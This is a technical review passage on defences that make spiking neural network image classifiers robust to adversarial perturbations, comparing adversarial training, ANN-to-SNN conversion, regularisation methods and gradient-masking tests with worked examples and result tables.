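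An attack with k steps needs k forward and backward passes, and the weight update needs one more. In an SNN each pass covers T time steps, so a batch takes (k + 1) · T single-step passes in each direction. Ten-step PGD with T = 8 takes 88 such passes, compared with 11 for an ANN. SNN researchers therefore often use a single attack step, which reduces the number to 16. Even so, Özdenizci and Legenstein needed about 23 hours to train a VGG-11 SNN on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack, but only about 11 hours to train the corresponding ANN with ten-step PGD. Both ran for 200 epochs.

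A common choice for the single step is random-step FGSM (RFGSM). It moves every pixel up or down at random by a small amount α, computes the gradient there, and uses the rest of the budget, ε − α, for a step in the gradient's direction.

If the surrogate gradient points in a poor direction, the network trains on images that are less harmful than the perturbation budget allows. The network can also lower its training loss without becoming more robust, by making the surrogate used in training uninformative. Özdenizci and Legenstein suspect that this happens in end-to-end adversarial training, because changing the surrogate made their attacks on such networks much stronger. They also found that fine-tuning SNNs with budgets above 2/255 was unstable, so they trained at 2/255 and tested at up to 8/255.

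### Early adversarial training of SNNs

*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* avoided surrogate gradients by using two-layer networks whose neurons fire at random, so the probability of each output varies smoothly with the weights. The attack targets the class with the lowest predicted probability. It tries every permitted change to a single spike, keeps the one that raises that class's probability the most, and repeats the search. Training uses the attacked version of each example in place of the original.

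Bagheri and colleagues tested adversarial training on small images of the handwritten digits 5 and 7, encoded as 2,048 input elements. When the attacker could flip ten elements, a normally trained network was right 45% of the time, worse than guessing between the two digits. Adversarial training with ten flips raised this to 87%. With spike-time input and five flips, adversarial training raised accuracy from 34.2% to 77.5% when the training attack could change all eight time steps, and to 60.3% when it could change only the first.

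HIRE-SNN (Kundu et al., 2021) applies the idea to deeper networks. It converts a normally trained ANN into an SNN and fine-tunes it on images with one-step adversarial noise that varies over time. The gains were small. Özdenizci and Legenstein fine-tuned a normally trained ANN in a way they consider analogous to HIRE-SNN, and the resulting network had almost no robustness against their ensemble of PGD attacks.

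### Limiting how much a perturbation grows

Regularised adversarial training (RAT), which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a penalty on the weights to keep perturbations from growing between layers. If an attack changes a layer's input by δ, the layer's weighted sum changes by Wδ. The spectral norm of the matrix W is the most it can stretch any vector. A perturbation could grow 86-fold across 11 layers if each layer can stretch it by a factor of 1.5, but less than threefold if the factor is 1.1.

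The Lipschitz constant K describes this sensitivity for the whole network. It is the smallest number for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs. A small enough K proves that an input has no adversarial example within a given budget. But *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that computing K is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for networks in general. Controlling the spectral norm of each layer is much easier. If the activations between layers do not stretch anything either, the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on K.

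RAT adapts a method for ANNs called Parseval networks, which pushes weight matrices towards orthogonality with a penalty of the form

β · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector. A matrix that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another has a penalty of (4 − 1)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 9.56, times β. Simply shrinking all the weights would also lower the spectral norm, but it would weaken the useful signal along with the perturbation.

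The bound does not apply directly to spiking neurons, because an arbitrarily small change in potential can add or remove a whole spike. *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) explains that RAT therefore aims to limit the distance between a layer's spikes before and after the perturbation. The penalty is thus a plausible heuristic rather than a guarantee.

Ding and colleagues tested their network, SNN-RAT, against FGSM, RFGSM and 7-step PGD. On CIFAR-100 (WRN-16, T = 8), its robust accuracy was 11.31% under PGD at ε = 8/255 when the attack used the same surrogate gradient as training. Özdenizci and Legenstein lowered this to 7.76% by running the same attack with their ensemble of gradients.

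It is unclear how much of this robustness comes from the penalty. On TinyImageNet (VGG-11, T = 8, 20-step PGD with the ensemble, ε = 4/255), adversarial training with RFGSM alone gave 14.55% robust accuracy, and SNN-RAT gave 16.63%. With leaky neurons, RFGSM alone did better, with 12.42% compared to 11.37% for SNN-RAT. SNN-RAT's clean accuracy was about 1.5 points lower in both cases.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (2024) adds a loss term that favours input gradients with few non-zero elements. Another method separately trains each time step's prediction to be robust.

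### TRADES and its weighting coefficient

Standard adversarial training uses only attacked images. TRADES uses each image in both its clean and its attacked form:

loss = CE( f(x), y ) + λ · KL( f(x′) ‖ f(x) )

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image, which trains the network to classify that image correctly. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one. The attack maximises this divergence. Training reduces it, without using the correct label, so that the network gives the same answer for both images.

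The coefficient λ (here a weight in the loss, not the neuron's leak) sets how much clean accuracy the network should give up for stability. Suppose there are two classes and training could produce either of two networks. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. Network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6.

| | CE | KL | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
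| Network A | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Network B | 0.357 | 0.023 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

A, which is more confident on the clean image, has the lower TRADES loss at λ = 0.5, but B has the lower loss at λ = 2, even though it is no better under attack. TRADES penalizes differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, and a model can reduce these differences by becoming less confident on clean images as well as by becoming more confident on attacked ones.

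Özdenizci and Legenstein trained ANNs on CIFAR-10 using the TRADES loss with λ = 6. They also trained ANNs with MART, a related loss that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. They trained an SNN from scratch with the TRADES loss and a one-step attack (CIFAR-10, VGG-11, T = 8). It had 91.75% clean accuracy but only 6.70% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with the ensemble at ε = 8/255.

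### Converting a robust ANN

Özdenizci and Legenstein obtained better results by moving most of the adversarial training to an ANN, where gradients are exact and attack steps are cheap. Their method has four stages:

1. Train an ANN adversarially with ten-step PGD, using standard adversarial training, TRADES or MART.
2. Copy its weights into an SNN of the same structure, with spiking neurons in place of the ReLU activations. Keep the learned scale and shift of each batch normalisation layer, which standardises the signals inside the network, but estimate the means and variances again from the spiking activity.
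3. Set the firing thresholds layer by layer. For each layer, run training images for 100 time steps, take the 99.7th percentile of the neurons' summed inputs, and use that as the threshold. Afterwards, multiply all thresholds by 0.3 (or 0.1 on some datasets) so that enough spikes reach the later layers.
4. Fine-tune the weights, thresholds and normalisation together with the TRADES loss and RFGSM at ε = 2/255.

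Without the final fine-tuning stage, the network is no better than chance at T = 8. One epoch of fine-tuning brings it to 87.25% clean and 11.42% robust accuracy, and 60 epochs bring it to 92.14% and 13.18%. Most of the robustness therefore appears within the first epoch, which suggests that it comes from the ANN.

The table supports this by comparing VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 (T = 8) that differ in their starting weights and subsequent training. Robust accuracy is measured against 20-step PGD with the ensemble at ε = 8/255.

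| Starting weights | Training as an SNN | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 93.73% | 0.00% |
| Random | TRADES | 91.75% | 6.70% |
| Random | RAT | 90.74% | 10.06% |
| Normally trained ANN | TRADES | 93.53% | 0.74% |
| Adversarially trained ANN | Ordinary | 92.18% | 10.03% |
| Adversarially trained ANN | TRADES | 92.14% | 13.18% |

An SNN initialized from a robust ANN is as robust as SNN-RAT, even without further training on attacked images. Robust fine-tuning raises its robust accuracy by about three points. A more robust ANN gives a more robust SNN. Starting from an ANN trained with TRADES instead of standard adversarial training raised the SNN's robust accuracy from 13.18% to 19.65%. Using an ANN trained at ε = 8/255 and a larger weight on the KL term during fine-tuning raised it to 26.90%. However, training at larger perturbation budgets usually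 lowers clean accuracy.

Özdenizci and Legenstein tested these networks more thoroughly than most SNN defences are tested. They ran PGD with up to 40 steps and three versions of APGD, all with the ensemble, and added transfer attacks and Square Attack. Targeted APGD was the strongest attack. It reduced the accuracy of the network converted from the TRADES ANN to 16.11%, which was still about twice that of SNN-RAT. The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-100 (WRN-16, T = 8, ε = 8/255), where the same attack left the converted networks with between 5.41% and 6.43% accuracy and SNN-RAT with 4.72%.

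Robust conversion also helps against most non-adversarial image corruption. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy was 83.85% for a converted network and 81.22% for a normally trained SNN. But the converted network did worse on fog (74.9% against 80.9%) and slightly worse on low contrast.

### Robust networks with few connections

Small devices often have little memory as well as little power. Schmolli and colleagues extended robust conversion to networks in which most weights are zero and need no storage. They train an ANN adversarially, then learn a score for how much each weight matters to the adversarial loss. They remove the least important weights, convert the remaining network and fine-tune it without restoring any connections.

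The table compares this with adversarial training of sparse SNNs from scratch. All networks are VGG-16 with 90% of the weights removed (CIFAR-10, T = 8, ε = 8/255). Both attacks use the ensemble.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | APGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, random connections | 87.4% | 11.9% | 8.8% | 40.6 hours |
| From scratch, the ANN's connections | 88.2% | 9.7% | 7.1% | about the same |
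| Conversion | 89.5% | 26.1% | 21.1% | 24.5 hours |

Copying only the ANN's pattern of connections did not help, so the benefit must come from its weights. Some of the benefit may come from extra data, because the ANN also trained on additional images with machine-generated labels. When Schmolli and colleagues added penalties from earlier SNN defences, including RAT, to try to improve the networks trained from scratch, training became unstable.

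Removing 70% of the weights did not reduce robust accuracy, which was 28.2% compared with 27.9% for the dense network. When 99% were removed, pruning the smallest weights left 44.9% clean and 9.2% robust accuracy, while learning both the weights' importance scores and the share to remove from each layer left 85.2% clean and 22.9% robust accuracy. The network pruned with the learned method fired about 14% more spikes than the dense one, but each spike travelled along far fewer connections, and its estimated energy use was 8.6 times lower.

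Converting an ANN to an SNN loses more robustness on harder data. On TinyImageNet (VGG-11, ε = 4/255, ten-step PGD), the dense ANN kept 23.5% accuracy, and the SNN converted from it kept 8.9% under the ensemble of attacks. The ensemble gives the attacker more attempts, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, since RGA alone reduced the SNN's accuracy to 16.4%.

### Mixed training data and the dominant gradient

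Occasionally inserting a batch of attacked images into training on clean ones can ruin an SNN's accuracy. Zhang, Hu and Min (2025), in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, trained VGG-5 and VGG-11 SNNs on clean CIFAR-10 images and replaced one batch per epoch with FGSM images. Accuracy collapsed, as it did when they inserted a clean batch into training on attacked images. An attacker who controls only a small part of the training data could exploit this by concentrating it in one batch. Robust conversion also mixes clean and attacked images, but within every batch, and its training is stable.

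Zhang and colleagues blame sharp curvature in the loss. The spectral radius of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, measures the sharpest curvature in any direction. When the curvature is very sharp, a small weight change in the wrong direction raises the loss a lot. Zhang and colleagues argue that direct encoding makes the curvature worse by feeding in the same image at every time step, so the gradients from all time steps reinforce the same directions. They add that backpropagation through time can amplify gradients exponentially with the number of time steps, T.

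The exponential part of this explanation is doubtful. It requires signals to grow at each time step, but their neurons have a time constant of 1.1. In the usual discrete neuron model, the potential then keeps only about 9% of its value per step, so signals carried through it should shrink quickly.

Their remedy removes the strongest component from every weight update. Zhang, Hu and Min (2026), in *Robustify Spiking Neural Networks via Dominant Singular Deflation under Heterogeneous Training Vulnerability*, call it dominant singular deflation (DSD). For each layer, the method arranges the gradient as a matrix G and applies singular value decomposition:

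G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … , with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

It then drops the first term and updates the weights with the rest. If the singular values are 5, 2 and 1, this removes 25/30, or 83%, of the gradient's squared length. The method has nothing to tune and adds no overhead at inference.

The table gives results from the 2025 version, which calls the same method dominant eigencomponent projection. These results are for VGG-11 with T = 4 and ε = 8/255. Adversarial training used FGSM at ε = 2/255.

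| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.75% | 8.19% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary with DSD | 90.21% | 55.86% | 31.44% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 91.16% | 38.20% | 14.07% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with DSD | 86.62% | 74.43% | 44.38% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 69.69% | 16.31% | 8.49% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial with DSD | 64.21% | 43.91% | 27.11% |

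These gains are large, but the measured curvature fell only modestly. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the average spectral radius fell from 262 (standard deviation 78) to 210 (standard deviation 60).

DSD also only partly solves the problem that motivated it. With one attacked batch per epoch, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.21% to 40.58%. With five, it fell to 12.07%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, but the same network classified 34.85% of FGSM images correctly. The attack raised accuracy instead of lowering it, possibly because the network had learned to identify the correct class from the FGSM perturbation, which depends on the label.

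Besides FGSM and PGD, Zhang and colleagues tested transfer attacks, increased the number of PGD steps until accuracy levelled off, and applied a standard five-point checklist for gradient masking. They do not report varying the surrogate gradient. Özdenizci and Legenstein's networks passed the same five checks, but changing the surrogate gradient lowered their robust accuracy considerably.

### Discarding details that the label does not need

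Some training objectives are designed to improve robustness without using attacked images. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a classifier stores many image details it does not need, and that an attacker can exploit them. Its method, SCIB, penalises the network for keeping these details.

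If X is the image, Y its label and S the network's internal representation, the information that S contains about X splits into two parts:

I(X; S) = I(S; Y) + I(X; S | Y)

I(S; Y) is the information the representation carries about the label, and I(X; S | Y) is the information it carries about the particular image beyond its label, such as the background or the exact pose. SCIB penalises only I(X; S | Y), whereas an ordinary information bottleneck penalises all of I(X; S) and can remove useful information too.

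Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large network, so SCIB minimises an upper bound. The network turns each image into a normal distribution over possible representations, and each class has a learned normal distribution of its own. The loss is

CE + β · KL( distribution for the image ‖ distribution for its class ).

For two one-dimensional distributions with variance 1 and means 2 apart, the KL term is 2, which adds 0.8 to the loss at the default β of 0.4. The penalty draws images of the same class together, while the cross-entropy term keeps the classes apart.

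Zha and colleagues tested SCIB on a VGG-9 network against FGSM, 7-step PGD and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start. The table gives their PGD results at ε = 8/255.

| Dataset and time steps | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, SCIB | PGD, ordinary | PGD, SCIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, T = 4 | 92.94% | 89.69% | 0.02% | 26.65% |
| CIFAR-10, T = 8 | 93.53% | 87.73% | 0.02% | 16.09% |
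| CIFAR-100, T = 4 | 73.80% | 64.73% | 0.01% | 6.29% |
| CIFAR-100, T = 8 | 74.33% | 61.53% | 0.02% | 7.55% |

SCIB also reduced estimated energy use by 24.9%, because the network fired fewer spikes. But on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by 9 to 13 points, while accuracy under attack rose by 6 to 8 points. Zha and colleagues suggest combining SCIB with adversarial training and do not present it as a replacement. They report no tests with APGD, several surrogates or black-box attacks, so the robust accuracies may be too high.

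Their results for FEEL-SNN, the frequency-filtering defence, show how uncertain such comparisons are. Under 7-step PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they measured 1.73% robust accuracy at T = 4, while Zhang and colleagues list 28.35%. The networks differ, but the gap between the two figures is as large as SCIB's gain.

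## Sparse gradients and membrane potentials near the threshold

A spiking neuron whose potential is close to its threshold weakens the network in two ways. A tiny change in input can make it gain or lose a spike. It also gives the attacker a large surrogate gradient, because surrogates peak at the threshold. Several defences therefore train the network to keep potentials away from the threshold, or to have small or sparse input gradients. These defences raise robust accuracy considerably, especially in combination with adversarial training. But the gradient they shrink is only a surrogate, so an attack may fail because the output has become more stable, or only because the attacker has lost a useful gradient.

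### The probability of a flip

Wang, Zhang and colleagues calculate how often random noise flips a neuron. For a potential V, a threshold θ and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, their result is equivalent to

P(flip) = Φ( −|V − θ| / σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a threshold of 1 and noise of 0.1, a neuron at 0.95 is half a standard deviation from the threshold and flips with a probability of about 0.31. At 0.5, the probability is less than one in a million.

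An attacker chooses perturbations deliberately, so a neuron is safe from an attack only if its membrane potential is farther from the threshold than the attack can move it.

In a deterministic SNN with direct encoding, keeping every first-layer membrane potential far enough from the threshold would guarantee robustness. No first-layer neuron would change whether it spikes at any time step, so the second layer would receive the same spikes and the output could not change. Suppose a first-layer neuron has 27 inputs with weights of size 0.1, and pixels range from 0 to 1. An attack at ε = 8/255 can shift its input by at most 27 × 0.1 × 8/255 = 0.085 per step. If the neuron keeps half its potential at each step and adds the full input, the shift in its potential stays below 0.17. But every first-layer neuron would need this distance from the threshold at every time step, and 64 filters on a 32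 × 32 image make 65,536 neurons. The defences in this section only reduce the problem on average.

### Sparsity regularisation

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, Liu, Bu and colleagues start from the observation that SNNs withstand random noise far better than adversarial perturbations. They measure both by the change in f_y, the probability that the network gives the correct class y. Random vulnerability is the average squared change under uniform noise of up to ε per pixel. Adversarial vulnerability is the largest squared change within the same limits. For small ε, their theorem states that

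3 ≤ adversarial vulnerability / random vulnerability ≤ 3 · (number of non-zero elements in g),

where g is the gradient of f_y with respect to the pixels.

The proof assumes the network is linear near the image. The worst perturbation is then a single signed step, as in FGSM, so the squared change is ε²‖g‖₁², where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradients. Uniform noise has a variance of ε²/3 per pixel, so the average squared change is ε²‖g‖₂²/3, where ‖g‖₂² is the sum of the squared gradients. The ratio is therefore 3‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂², which lies between the two limits.

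However, a sparser gradient does not by itself weaken an attack. For an image of four pixels with g = (1, 1, 1, 1), the adversarial vulnerability is 16ε² and the ratio is 12. With g = (4, 0, 0, 0), the adversarial vulnerability is still 16ε², and the ratio falls to 3 only because random noise does more harm.

The method, sparsity regularisation (SR), has a better justification than the theorem suggests. Minimising the number of non-zero elements is NP-hard, so Liu, Bu and colleagues penalise ‖g‖₁ instead, and to a first approximation ‖g‖₁ is what determines the damage from an attack. Penalising it directly would require a second round of backpropagation, and SNNs would not train that way. SR estimates it from real forward passes:

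1. Run the image x and compute f_y from the spike counts of the correct class and its strongest rival.
2. Backpropagate with a surrogate to find d, the sign of the gradient for each pixel.
3. Move the image by h = 0.01 in the direction d and run it again.
4. Add β · |f_y(x + h·d) − f_y(x)| / h to the cross-entropy loss, where β sets the penalty's strength.

If the step changes the two spike counts from 4 and 3 to 5 and 3, f_y rises from 0.73 to 0.88. With β = 0.008, the penalty is 0.12.

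Liu, Bu and colleagues stress that this differs from adversarial training because the step raises the correct class's probability instead of lowering it. They recommend a small step so that the estimate is accurate, but their step of 0.01 is slightly larger than the 2/255 budget in their own adversarial training. The two methods therefore perturb the input by similar amounts.

The table gives their results for a WRN-16 on CIFAR-10 (T = 8, ε = 8/255). The attacks use an ensemble of three surrogates and RGA, the method based on firing rates.

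| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | APGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.89% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SR | 86.57% | 11.70% | 8.25% |
| Adversarial | 90.97% | 14.62% | 9.13% |
| Adversarial with SR | 85.63% | 36.74% | 29.03% |

SR alone lowers clean accuracy more than adversarial training does and gives slightly less robustness. Combining the two more than doubles the robust accuracy of either alone. On CIFAR-100 with the same architecture, adding SR to adversarial training raised accuracy under APGD from 4.88% to 13.32% and lowered clean accuracy from 67.37% to 60.37%. Liu, Bu and colleagues acknowledge this loss as the method's main limitation, and *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) also links sparser gradients to lower clean accuracy.

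The loss of clean accuracy was much smaller on event data. For a VGG-11 on CIFAR10-DVS, SR alone raised accuracy under 50-step PGD (ε = 0.031) from 4.4% to 27.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. SR also trains faster than multi-step adversarial training. One epoch on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11 took 193 seconds with SR, 459 with five-step PGD adversarial training, and 65 with ordinary training.

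### Shaping the distribution of potentials

*MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) penalises the membrane potentials inside the network instead of the input gradient. By the chain rule, the input gradient is a product of factors from the leak, the weights and the surrogate gradient. RAT's penalty acts on the weights and FEEL-SNN changes the leak, while MPD-SGR reduces the surrogate gradient factor.

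Their surrogate is a triangle that falls to zero at a distance γ from the threshold, so only potentials within this window pass on a gradient. Batch normalisation sets the mean and spread of each channel's input, and the potentials in a channel roughly follow a normal distribution. If μ is the average of V − θ and σ is the standard deviation, the share of potentials in the window is

Ω = Φ( (μ + γ)/σ ) − Φ( (μ − γ)/σ ).

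Training adds the average of Ω over channels, time steps and all layers except the output layer to the loss.

With γ = 1, μ = −1 and σ = 1, 48% of potentials are in the window. Lowering the mean to −2 reduces this to 16%, while doubling the standard deviation reduces it to 34%. In the extended version, *MPD-SGR* (2025), training both lowered the mean and widened the spread. But a wider spread does not always help. At μ = −2, doubling σ raises the share from 16% to 24%. Ω is also a crude measure because it counts potentials at the edge of the window, which carry almost no gradient, the same as those at the threshold.

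The same gradients train the network, so a strong penalty makes learning harder. Of the penalty weights tested between 0.01 and 0.1, about 0.05 gave the best balance between clean and robust accuracy.

The table gives results for VGG-11 (T = 8, 7-step PGD, ε = 8/255). The baselines already use RAT's weight penalty.

| Dataset and training | Clean, baseline | Clean, MPD-SGR | PGD, baseline | PGD, MPD-SGR |
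|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.49% | 91.63% | 0.88% | 20.55% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 91.41% | 90.69% | 22.95% | 33.38% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 72.82% | 70.42% | 0.27% | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 69.43% | 69.56% | 9.23% | 22.23% |

These gains are large, and the loss of clean accuracy is small. The size of that loss on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because the extended version gives 90.69% instead of 91.63% for ordinary training, which would double the loss to 1.8 points.

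MPD-SGR also improves robustness with noisy encodings. On TinyImageNet with VGG-16, it raised accuracy under PGD from 0.01% to 5.72% with direct encoding and from 13.75% to 17.60% with randomised smoothing coding. Clean accuracy fell by 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points, respectively.

### Limiting how far potentials move

A neuron can also become safer if the attack moves its potential less. In *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks*, Ding, Pan and colleagues compare the same neuron's potential on a clean and an attacked image. Until the neuron fires in either case, the difference e(t) follows

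e(t) = λ e(t−1) + W Δs(t),

where λ is the share of the potential that the neuron keeps and Δs(t) is the change in its incoming spikes. Resets make the true difference jump after a spike, so Ding, Pan and colleagues leave them out and call the simplified equation membrane potential perturbation dynamics (MPPD). Unlike a count of changed spikes, e(t) registers a perturbation that has not yet flipped the neuron. With λ = 0.99, an input shift of 0.1 per step adds up to 0.77 after eight steps.

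They also state a limit on how much a layer can amplify a perturbation over time:

‖e‖ ≤ √(1/(1 − λ)) · ‖W‖ · ‖Δs‖

The stated limit does not hold in general. Suppose λ = 0.5, and a neuron with a single weight of 1 receives one extra spike at each of three steps. Then e is 1, 1.5 and 1.75 at those steps, with a Euclidean length of 2.51, which exceeds the stated limit of 2.45. The proof omits the cross terms when squaring a sum, and including them gives a factor of 1/(1 − λ). The stated limit holds for the paper's networks, with λ = 0.99 and T = 8, because a perturbation has too few steps to build up.

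During training, the network processes a clean and an attacked version of each image, and the loss includes the squared values of e in the last spiking layer. Ding, Pan and colleagues also replace the usual neurons with dynamic LIF (DLIF) neurons, which multiply the leak factor by a learned number at each time step.

The benefit of the penalty varied widely between networks and datasets. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (T = 8, ε = 8/255), it raised a VGG-11's accuracy under ten-step APGD from 23.05% to 33.25% but lowered clean accuracy from 90.07% to 87.21%. For a WRN-16, robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-11, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 13.64% to 13.15%.

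The learned leak factors stayed close to 1 and contributed little, adding about half a point of accuracy under 40-step PGD in a comparison on VGG-5. The attacks used the same triangular surrogate as training, so all of these robust accuracies may be too high.

### Threshold Guarding Optimization

Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), the defence of Wang and colleagues, combines a margin penalty with noisy neurons. The penalty for each neuron is

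max(0, m − |V − θ|),

where m is the desired margin. With θ = 1 and m = 0.2, a potential of 0.95 costs 0.15 and a potential of 0.7 costs nothing. The penalty pushes a neuron at 0.95 down and a neuron at 1.05 up, so it does not simply silence the network.

A constant weight on this penalty worked badly. A large one prevented the network from learning early in training, and a small one left too many neurons near the threshold. TGO therefore raises the weight β over the course of training:

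β = ½ β_max · [1 − cos(π · epoch / total epochs)]

With β_max = 0.4 and 300 epochs, the weight is about 0.06 after 75 epochs, 0.2 after 150 and 0.4 at the end. In a trained network, this reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%.

Some neurons stay near the threshold because the classification depends on them. To make them less sensitive to small changes in potential, TGO adds normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.4 to every potential. A neuron with potential V and threshold θ then fires with probability Φ((V − θ)/σ), where σ = 0.63 is the standard deviation of the noise. If the threshold is 1, an attack that raises a potential from 0.95 to 1.05 always adds a spike without noise, but only raises the probability of a spike from 47% to 53% with it.

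The noise makes neurons far from the threshold more sensitive to small changes in potential. Raising a potential from 0.5 to 0.6 would not affect a deterministic neuron, but it raises a noisy neuron's firing probability from 21% to 26%. Wang and colleagues' derivation shows that more noise lowers sensitivity only within one standard deviation of the threshold. Further away, it raises sensitivity, which works against the margin penalty. Because the noise spreads sensitivity across more neurons, its benefit must come largely from what the network learns under noise, or from noisier gradients for the attacker.

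The table gives TGO's results for a WRN-16 on CIFAR-10 (T = 4, ε = 8/255).

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.32% | 14.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with TGO | 88.79% | 51.40% | 11.67% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial | 91.32% | 39.14% | 21.15% | 12.93% |
| Adversarial with TGO | 88.16% | 63.03% | 42.52% | 20.11% |
| RAT | 91.44% | 42.02% | 23.90% | 14.18% |
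| RAT with TGO | 87.33% | 69.16% | 54.59% | 33.13% |

With RAT, TGO more than doubles accuracy under 40-step PGD but lowers clean accuracy by about four points. Without adversarial training, TGO provides almost no protection against the same attack, although the network's accuracy under FGSM is 51.40%. The gains are less consistent on CIFAR-100, where TGO lowers the accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-11 under 40-step PGD from 7.52% to 6.59%.

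Wang and colleagues also tested the two components separately, using VGG-11 on CIFAR-100. The results under RFGSM, an attack that takes a small random step before computing the gradient, are informative.

| Training and component | Clean accuracy | FGSM | RFGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 5.9% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, margin only | 64.3% | 17.1% | 25.9% | 0.5% |
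| Ordinary, noise only | 70.6% | 8.1% | 31.7% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, both | 66.9% | 21.5% | 39.1% | 0.5% |
| RAT | 67.8% | 20.9% | 46.2% | 6.9% |
| RAT, margin only | 61.4% | 26.2% | 42.7% | 6.2% |
| RAT, noise only | 68.1% | 25.2% | 50.1% | 9.1% |
| RAT, both | 63.3% | 33.8% | 50.8% | 9.3% |

Under ordinary training, the margin penalty alone lowers clean accuracy by about seven points. It raises accuracy by 11 points under FGSM but only about one under RFGSM, which takes a small random step before computing the gradient. Since that step removes most of the benefit, the penalty probably works more by making the gradient at the original image misleading than by stabilising the output.

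With RAT, the margin penalty alone lowers accuracy under 40-step PGD. The noise alone provides nearly all of TGO's gain against that attack without lowering clean accuracy. Adding the margin penalty to the noise raises accuracy under the attack by another 0.2 points but lowers clean accuracy by 4.8 points.

### When a smaller gradient means a more stable output

The theory behind SR, MPD-SGR and TGO uses a derivative to approximate the change in the network's output or loss. But an SNN's output changes in jumps, so all three methods substitute a surrogate gradient. This is not the actual slope of the output, so bounding it does not limit how much the output can change.

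Wang and colleagues and the extended *MPD-SGR* also give a bound that does not use the surrogate. They argue that the network is a linear function of its input (plus a constant) as long as no neuron flips, so the steepest such function the attacker can reach limits how much an attack can change the output. This works for ANNs with ReLU activations, because their output is continuous. But with direct encoding and an output computed from spikes, an SNN's output stays constant until a neuron flips, and can then jump. The slopes in the bound are therefore all zero, and the bound leaves out the jumps, which account for all of the change in the output.

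Rescaling a network can make a gradient vanish without making the network more robust. If a neuron's potential is 0.2 below its threshold and an attack can raise it by 0.3, the attack can make the neuron fire. If all weights, biases and thresholds in the spiking layers are then multiplied by ten, the potential is 2 below the threshold and the attack can raise it by 3. Every neuron still fires as before on every image, so robustness is unchanged. But a triangular surrogate with γ = 1 falls from 0.8 to zero for this neuron, and the change would be an improvement by both Ω and the margin penalty. An attacker could recover the gradient by making the surrogate ten times wider.

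The networks in these experiments mostly have fixed thresholds, so training cannot rescale them in exactly this way. However, the learned scale and shift in batch normalisation can have the same effect at the first time step. The wider spread of potentials under MPD-SGR could be partly due to this rescaling.

If the neuron moves to 0.5 below its threshold and the attack can still raise it by only 0.3, the attack can no longer flip it, even though the neuron's surrogate gradient is 0.5 and the attacker can follow it. Stability depends on the distance to the threshold relative to how far the attack can move the potential. RAT's weight penalty and the MPPD penalty limit that movement, and adversarial training does so indirectly. This may be why TGO gains so much more against 40-step PGD when it is combined with RAT.

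SR is less exposed to this problem because its penalty measures a change in real spikes and uses only the sign of the surrogate gradient, so scaling the gradient down would not reduce the penalty. Training could still reduce it by making the gradient's direction uninformative, so that the test step has no effect but a different step would. Liu, Bu and colleagues add to this concern when they write that each image would ideally sit in a local minimum, leaving attackers "unable to generate adversarial examples through gradient-based methods". That would be gradient masking unless the output were also stable further from the image.

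### Tests for gradient masking

Robustness to random noise can be tested without gradients. Under uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, SR raised the accuracy of a WRN-16 on CIFAR-10 from 67.5% to 86.3%, and MPD-SGR raised that of a VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 from 49.9% to 64.2%. Both methods therefore make the output more stable under random perturbations, but this does not guarantee stability under worst-case ones. Adding adversarial training to SR, for instance, greatly improved robustness to PGD but lowered accuracy under noise to 81.9%.

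SR also performed well when the attacker varied the surrogate. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD for VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 (T = 8, ε = 8/255).

| Gradients in the attack | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with SR |
|---|---|---|
| Training surrogate only | 21.32% | 33.67% |
| Three surrogates and RGA | 18.18% | 30.54% |
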